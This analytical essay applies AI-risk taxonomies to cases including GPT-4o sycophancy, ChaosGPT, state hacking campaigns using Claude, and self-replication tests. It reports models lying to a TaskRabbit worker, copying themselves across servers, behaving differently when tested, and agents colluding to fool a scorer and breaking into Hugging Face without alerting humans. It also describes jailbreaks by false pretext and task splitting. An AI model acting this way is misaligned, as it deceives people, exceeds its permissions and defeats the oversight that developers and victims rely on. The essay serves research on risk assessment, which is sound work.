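In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be true, but it is a less convincing answer to the broader accusation about sycophancy, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be in serious distress, even if it doesn't know which ones.

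The California cases were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. By then there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### Can outsiders tell what a company knew?

Whether a harm counts as "worse than expected" or as willful indifference depends on what people inside the company believed, which outsiders usually can't see. The company also has good reason to say it was surprised. TASRA's X-corp passes its audit even though its own employees have complained, so an analyst who relied on the auditors would misclassify it. If such cases were typical, TASRA's classifications would mostly favor companies that keep quiet.

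The GPT-4o case tests this objection fairly well because much of the internal record became public. On 2 May 2025, four days after it began the rollback, OpenAI disclosed that some testers had expressed doubts and that it had gone ahead anyway. The April release provisionally fits "worse than expected", because the testers had noticed something odd about the model's manner but had not predicted a substantial risk to society.

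However, OpenAI's account was incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Four said that test users were more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI chose.

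The reporters also found that the March version OpenAI returned to was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusional thinking.

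By the end of April, OpenAI knew that its chatbot flattered people. It is less certain that the company expected them to come to serious harm. In March, its leaders had received puzzling emails from users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

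OpenAI was, however, working on a remedy, and by June its head of safety systems was telling staff about efforts to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI released a safer model within about four months, whereas X-corp never finds a convenient time to change anything. Negligence, or indifference by some managers but not others, may best describe that period.

OpenAI's later decisions are harder to excuse as ignorance. After GPT-5 appeared, the company estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause their condition, but OpenAI now had an estimate of how many vulnerable people were using it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said that month that OpenAI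 had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. If that personality brought the old harms back, OpenAI could not plausibly call them unexpected.

The objection is therefore partly right. Outsiders could eventually learn a lot about individual decisions, but only because OpenAI published an explanation and dozens of employees talked to reporters. Courts may be able to learn more, since the petitioners in the Superior Court of California expected to examine terabytes of electronic records and question company witnesses under oath.

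Internal records can't show that a company expected a harm it never looked for. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations. A company can therefore stay in TASRA's more forgivable type by not checking for harm. In their discussion of willful indifference, Critch and Russell suggest that companies with many users could be required to keep accounts of how their products affect those users' well-being.

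## ChaosGPT and state-backed hacking: AI that serves a hostile user

The person who started ChaosGPT in April 2023 at least nominally wanted it to cause harm, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI did not intend harm with Tay or GPT-4o. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, the open-source program that lets a language model break a goal into steps and work through them. Its user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023).

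### What ChaosGPT did

The user ran the program in "continuous" mode, which kept it running until it finished its task. The program searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it then concluded that it needed more power to get such a weapon, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people without breaking the law. It then began using Twitter.

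ChaosGPT also started a helper agent, based on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching Google on its own. By the time Vice described the experiment, ChaosGPT had affected the world only by posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

Accounts differ on which model ChaosGPT used. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the project bypassed the safety filters of GPT-4, which was then a month old, while The Decoder says it ran on the older GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface. If The Decoder is right, the experiment shows little about what the best model of the time could have done.

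Hendrycks and colleagues attribute ChaosGPT's failure to its inability to make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Shevlane and colleagues list all three abilities as dangerous capabilities. ChaosGPT also announced its intentions in public and could not win over even another chatbot.

The experiment is better evidence of how people will use AI than of what AI can do. Someone gave an agent this goal within weeks of a new model's release. The user may have been joking, but that would not have mattered much if the agent had been able to carry it out.

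### Obeying one person and threatening everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ChaosGPT under malicious use, but they also describe it as an early glimpse of rogue AI. Their definition of rogue AI refers to goals "against our interests", which certainly include destroying humanity. But ChaosGPT's user gave it that goal, so whether such a system is rogue depends on whether "our" refers to the user or humanity.

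The definition also requires that people be unable to steer or stop the system. ChaosGPT does not meet this requirement, because its user could close the program and OpenAI could presumably have cut off its access to the model.

A more capable version would be harder to classify if someone ran it on hidden computers and wanted it to continue. The victims could not stop it, so to them it would look much like a machine that nobody controlled. But the police could look for the operator, who could end the attack. It therefore seems best to reserve "rogue" for a system that even its operator cannot stop, and to call this one an obedient weapon.

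Bengio, by contrast, counts obedient AI weapons as rogue AIs, and suggests that their builders might be motivated by hatred or anger at injustice, or be having a psychotic episode. People like this rarely cause catastrophes today because they are few and lack the means. Building a nuclear bomb takes enormous amounts of money and expertise, and one bomb destroys only a city or region. Bengio worries that a public recipe for a powerful autonomous AI would give them the means. He expected any hacker to be able to write instructions for a freely available model, and ChaosGPT's user had done little more than that.

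This argument is weaker if defenders have better AI than the attacker, as they probably would while large companies own the strongest models. But better AI may not be enough in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker with an engineered disease has the advantage, because one outbreak can spread around the world before anyone mounts a defense.

The malicious-use category also includes people who mean no harm. Some well-known AI scientists have said that humanity should accept being succeeded by AI, and some users may grow attached to a companion chatbot and demand that it become autonomous. A chatbot freed by such a user would no longer obey anyone. This case is less like ChaosGPT than the shared category suggests, although in both a person releases an agent on purpose.

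### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning the affected organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

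Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploration to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

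Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms testing defenses, and they divided the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude therefore served a hostile user without the information to recognize one, whereas ChaosGPT's user had stated the goal openly. Better refusals might have stopped ChaosGPT, but they are less useful against someone who hides the purpose of each request. In that case the developer has to look at the whole pattern of requests, and the attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them.

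The model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the report

Many security experts thought Anthropic had published too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that help other organizations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks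 but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in.

Other critics questioned the motives behind Anthropic's paper. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The researcher Daniel Card calls the affair a marketing stunt in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

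The 80% to 90% figure attracted the most doubt. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked more like advanced automation under human direction than true autonomy. Klein conceded part of this point. He said people had built the software framework that directed Claude, which was the hardest part of the system, and the attackers still needed a human operator. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

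Klein's account suggests that the percentage is easy to misread. It measures the share of tactical work, so it mostly leaves out the work of building the framework, and a decision that takes five minutes can matter more than hours of searching. Anthropic also corrected its shorter post a day after publication. The post had claimed thousands of requests per second, but the peak was thousands in total, often several per second. None of this casts much doubt on the basic story that hackers used a commercial model to break into real organizations. If people did more of the work than Anthropic estimated, the case is an even clearer example of misuse.

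### A stronger case in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger operation, in which hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with the Russian state. In one part of the operation, they took email records from at least eight organizations. In another, they stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

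The hackers had automated much of the work of evading their victims' defenses. AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer could. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows.

This is a stronger case than the 2025 campaign because Anthropic describes the thefts in much more detail and Microsoft had separately published a report in July on one of the group's methods. Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic's view of its own product. The hackers also did not have the best AI available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

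### Does it matter whether the attacker is a state?

Critch and Russell separate criminal weaponization from state weaponization, but an analyst who uses their tree must first decide who created the AI. If that is Anthropic, the espionage campaigns would, strangely, count as willful indifference, because Anthropic is one company that expected Claude to have a major impact, had warned that models like Claude could be dangerous, and did not intend harm.

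Anthropic's 2025 report says the company keeps releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities. A critic may find that reason too convenient. Either way, TASRA's label does not take the company's precautions into account.

It makes more sense to treat the hackers as the creators of the attack system, since they built the framework around Claude. Both espionage campaigns then count as state weaponization, if Anthropic identified the attackers correctly. Their scale is a problem for this classification, because a handful of break-ins in 2025 probably falls short of societal harm.

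Anthropic's 2026 report also describes thefts and extortion that fit the category of criminal weaponization, carried out by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one case, they stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work somewhat like temporary passwords, from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic's immediate response was much the same for spies and criminals. It disrupted their activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. Police may be able to arrest criminals afterward, but a government is unlikely to hand over its own spies, so the victims' governments have to consider sanctions, negotiation or retaliation. A state with strong laboratories can also replace an American model with its own. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought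 it so odd for Chinese state hackers to choose Claude that she suspected they wanted to be noticed.

TASRA is less helpful about what governments should do. Its suggestions for states are mostly about war, but espionage is common in peacetime, and countries that promise not to attack one another may keep spying.

States and criminals are also becoming harder to tell apart. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of government backing, but Anthropic's 2026 report says this is no longer reliable. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) cites two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate AI systems rather than by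 technical skill.

Investigators therefore need other clues. For the 2025 campaign, Klein cited its similarities to earlier Chinese operations and its targets, which would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Analysts should treat the answer to TASRA's last question as provisional in such cases.

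ChaosGPT is hard to classify for a different reason. It harmed nobody, so an analyst has to imagine that it succeeded in destroying humanity. If its user wanted people to die, the case is criminal weaponization. But if the user was making an amusing video and expected nothing to happen, the decision tree stops at the second question and the case is classified as "bigger than expected".

### Skill and resistance

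An evaluator who follows Shevlane and colleagues tests whether the model has the skills for an attack, and whether it resists malicious users who try to use those skills, without needing to know who the attacker is.

ChaosGPT's main model accepted the destructive goal, but the system lacked the skills to achieve it. The helper agent refused to join in, and so passed an informal version of the test for collusion with other AI systems.

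In the 2025 campaign, Claude was skilled enough to break into real networks, though the damage was far below the 2023 paper's threshold for extreme harm. The hackers got around its resistance by telling it a false story and giving it small tasks. Their framework tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, while people caught the model's errors. A test of Claude alone could therefore have underestimated what the hackers could do with it. Evaluators would get a more realistic result by giving the model good tools and a person to correct its mistakes.

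The rogue-AI category is of little use here because its main remedies are for systems that pursue their own goals, and Anthropic reported no sign that Claude was doing so. The malicious-use category in the same paper fits well. There, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies check who their customers are before giving them access, and that researchers develop ways to detect unusual activity even when users try to hide it. They discuss military cyberwarfare under the AI race, so state hacking also fits that category, which would lead a reader to consider the rivalry between governments as well.

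### When the attacker loses control

A hostile user can also launch an agent and then lose control of it. For example, a state hacking group could send an agent to steal military documents. The agent could then copy itself to computers that the group does not control and keep stealing after the group orders it to stop. Nothing like this happened in the 2025 campaign, in which people approved each major step.

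In their rogue-AI section, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a bad actor might give an agent ambitious goals and very little supervision, because an unrestricted agent is likely to be more effective. They suggest that these are perfect conditions for it to start seeking power. Bengio's example of a military AI that comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles is similar, because its makers want to do damage, but less than the AI would do.

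| Scheme | Does it record the hostile user? | Does it record the loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue-AI category alone | Only as background | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' full list | Yes, under malicious use | Yes, under rogue AIs |
| TASRA | Yes, and whether the user worked for a state | No |
| Extreme-risk evaluation | Yes, as weak resistance to malicious users | Yes, as pursuit of different goals or resistance to shutdown |

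The extreme-risk scheme handles the combination most easily, because its separate tests could reveal a weakness of each kind in the same model. But an investigator would still have to establish what happened in a particular attack. The full list by Hendrycks and colleagues is better suited to that, provided the investigator uses two categories instead of stopping at the first that fits.

An analyst could use TASRA's tree to classify the theft the hackers wanted separately from the damage they didn't want. The theft would count as state weaponization, and the damage might count as "worse than expected". This would show that the result went beyond the hackers' intentions, but not that the agent was resisting them.

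The response depends on whether the hackers still control the agent. While they do, another government can threaten or bargain with them to end the attack. Once they have lost control, threatening them can't end it, and they may be the people best able to explain how the agent works. Hendrycks and colleagues also want cloud companies to be legally liable for dangerous agents on their computers, which would give the companies a reason to find those agents and shut them down. This could work whether or not the agent still obeys anyone, unless it can evade the companies' monitoring.

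## The GPT-4 replication tests: a danger measured before any harm

An agent that escapes the people who launched it needs a computer to run on. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals tested whether the model could find one by itself. ARC Evals was a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became METR. The team also ran the same evaluation on Anthropic's Claude.

### The first tests

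A language model only produces text, so ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a program, known as scaffolding, that carried out the commands it wrote and returned the results. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4, starting with a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. They tested it on smaller tasks this would involve, such as preparing a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people online for simple jobs.

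OpenAI reported in March 2023 that the versions of GPT-4 that ARC Evals tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The team worked only with early versions and could not train them further for the tasks.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had the model reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

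Retellings often leave out the human help. According to Shevlane and colleagues, ARC used the model to generate deceptive messages for the worker, which is more accurate than saying that GPT-4 hired someone. The model could not operate a website, so a researcher did that part. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a believable lie when one suited its task, but it is poor evidence that the model could have run the whole scheme alone.

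Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means acquiring resources, copying oneself and coping with new problems. They set 12 tasks for agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, from looking up information to running a phishing campaign, while a person watched and could step in. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outside programmer reproduced results with a different agent, so the findings did not depend entirely on one team's software.

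The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had not trained it for replication. Despite the failures, Kinniment and colleagues thought their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

### From separate tasks to working copies

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), running them on new computers, and staying there. On 15 of 20 families of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

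This is a generous standard. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches one half when *p* is only about 7%. At that rate, a model with a single try at each of four such steps would complete all four about twice in 100,000 runs. RepliBench never joined its tasks into one run, so its results don't show how often a model would complete them all.

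Pan and colleagues seemed to find the opposite that year. The open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target computer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the two studies and rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. The conflict is milder than it seems, because Pan's team tested the steps of replication together, with a hard one removed, while the other study tested many skills separately.

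Air, Volkov and colleagues restored that step in a May 2026 experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a server, take its login details, and install a complete language model there with the software that lets it act. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
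|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they can break in and set up a model, not whether Claude could steal its own weights from Anthropic.

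Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a server in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended it.

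The servers were easy targets, each with a single simple flaw and no other defenses. The agents also did not have to earn money, pass a cloud company's identity checks, or stay hidden for weeks from people trying to remove them. The 81% is therefore not a good estimate of the chance that a model would survive on the open internet. That the targets were easy is less reassuring for newer models, though, since GPT-6 Astra later broke through a well-protected browser.

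### Precautions without a culprit

In the Palisade Research experiment by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B attacked only machines that the researchers had set up, and it did so on their instructions. The experiment therefore caused no harm that TASRA could classify. It does not fit the rogue-AI category either, because the model pursued no goal of its own. Extreme-risk evaluation suits this case much better, because a developer can act on the measured ability alone.

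Qwen3.6-27B probably doesn't meet the rule for a highly dangerous model, because spreading to badly protected servers would not by itself kill tens of thousands of people. But the result is already useful to companies whose servers have the same flaws, and to a developer deciding whether to publish a similar model's weights, because the developer can't recall them afterward.

The case for testing early depends on how hard replication would be to undo. People would have to disable every copy, and the first sign of trouble might come after there were many. In its early explanation of the tests, METR argued that "wait and see" was not good enough, because the damage from misaligned systems that could replicate and resist shutdown would be difficult to limit in advance. This reasoning does not assume that any existing model has the goal of escaping.

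Air and colleagues measured only whether models could replicate. They cite two earlier studies on whether models would try. In one, over half of the models attempted it when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after being told they would be replaced. Both studies created special conditions, so they show that such behavior is possible rather than how common it is.

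The refusals in the table show some resistance to a user who asks for an attack, but an attacker can reword the request, and the researchers used 22 versions of it. It is therefore reasonable to leave refusals out when estimating what the models can do.

Bengio's term "potentially rogue AI" also describes what a system could do, but his post contains no test for it. An evaluator applying his definition would have to decide whether a system could cause a catastrophe and whether its goals guarantee that it won't, and nobody knew how to obtain such a guarantee. Shevlane and colleagues proposed tests that measure only part of the danger Bengio described, but these tests can show whether a new model is closer to that danger than the last one.

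Companies have given replication less weight in their rules. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version left it out of the thresholds for those safeguards, as Air and colleagues point out. This may be defensible, because copying does little damage without other abilities, such as hacking, that companies can test separately. But the change came while success rates were rising from almost nothing, and a regulator who followed only the companies' thresholds might not notice the increase.

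### What a test can miss

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may not have found the right method. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Shevlane and colleagues call such undiscovered abilities a capability overhang. In the replication experiments, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but the helper agent it started found the model files in only 26%. This is a possible example of an overhang, since better instructions between the two agents might have raised the final score without any change to the model.

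Besides working harder to bring out a model's abilities, testers can leave a wide margin between the abilities they measure and the ones they fear, and test again when methods improve. These steps make it less likely that a criminal with less time and money will find a better method that the testers missed, though they don't prove that no such method exists.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. This is a serious problem for tests of propensity, whose only result is whether the model behaved well. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed.

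In a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to put pressure on a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they noticed they were being tested. The disagreement is hard to settle because either explanation would produce the same good score.

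Researchers can make tests harder for a model to distinguish from real work and compare its test results with its behavior in actual use. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest keeping some tests private, since a developer who trains a model on the tests, even by accident, may teach it only to pass them. Tests of ability are also somewhat protected because a model can hide a skill only if it can recognize the test and fail convincingly. GPT-4 probably could not have done this reliably in early 2023, so its failures are easier to believe than similar failures by a much stronger model would be.

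Evaluators also test only for the dangers they have thought of. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, some agents worked out that the same model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying the weights from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A security team watching for large files leaving the first machine would have missed it. A wider range of tests and monitoring after release both help, but a very capable model may find routes that no tester would have imagined.

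Finally, people may trust the results too much. The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the available tests. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that others can judge it.

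That conflicts with another concern in the 2023 proposal, that detailed results could help competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take its word for much of the reasoning.

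### METR's review of October 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. The report covered models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged several of the limits that Shevlane and colleagues had described in 2023: its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognize tests more often than it thought.

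Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

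Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question the company's reasoning but had little chance of finding a problem that Anthropic had not looked for. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A simple calculation shows why the reason for the low rating matters so much:

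P(catastrophe) = P(the model is able) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators can show that the first probability is below 1%. The risk is then below 1%, however little they know about the model's goals or the safeguards. Now suppose a stronger model is almost certainly able, and the evidence can show only that the second probability is below 20% and the third below 50%. The risk could then be as high as 10%, even though the model's goals and the company's safeguards are no worse, because the evaluators can no longer rely on a low first probability to limit it.

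The other two numbers may also get worse. A more capable model may be better at evading monitors. It may also be better at recognizing tests, which makes evidence about its propensity less reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards adequate for a weak model will be enough for a stronger one.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports. It adds that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so models scored too high for the tests to show what they still could not do. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning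 threshold.

Experience from real use can replace some of the lost evidence. In its earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Public use covers situations that laboratory tests would miss. But this evidence comes only after people have taken the risk, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would have the same clean record. Before releasing a model that can no longer be called too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs much better evidence about what it will try to do and whether anyone could stop it.

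## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: one incident under all three schemes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof.

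Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) focused on the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studying their messages and written reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Hugging Face had already published a 23-page report in July, according to Fortune (2026).

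### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers without internet access) and meant each to work alone. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave text there for other agents to find.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

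The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check their method, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

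The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. According to Cyber Daily, Hugging Face said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. Nobody had sent the agents, but to Hugging Face they looked just like agents sent by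 a hostile user.

Other agents meanwhile broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. California's attorney general says instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, as KQED points out, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

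### Damage and response

The agents reached Hugging Face by taking over a program that another company's customer was running in the cloud. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were not affected. The breach was serious for Hugging Face but far below any of the 2023 thresholds for catastrophe.

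Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for an "unprecedented response" that would include $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defenses and the release of details for others in the industry to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the activity, delayed some training, and built stricter sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping.

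### What the agents were after

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They use "motive" to mean the reasons that appear in this text. They counted the following reasons among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

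| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. This difference matters to developers because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to tamper with the scoring.

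Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few stopped. The agent that found the login credentials later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

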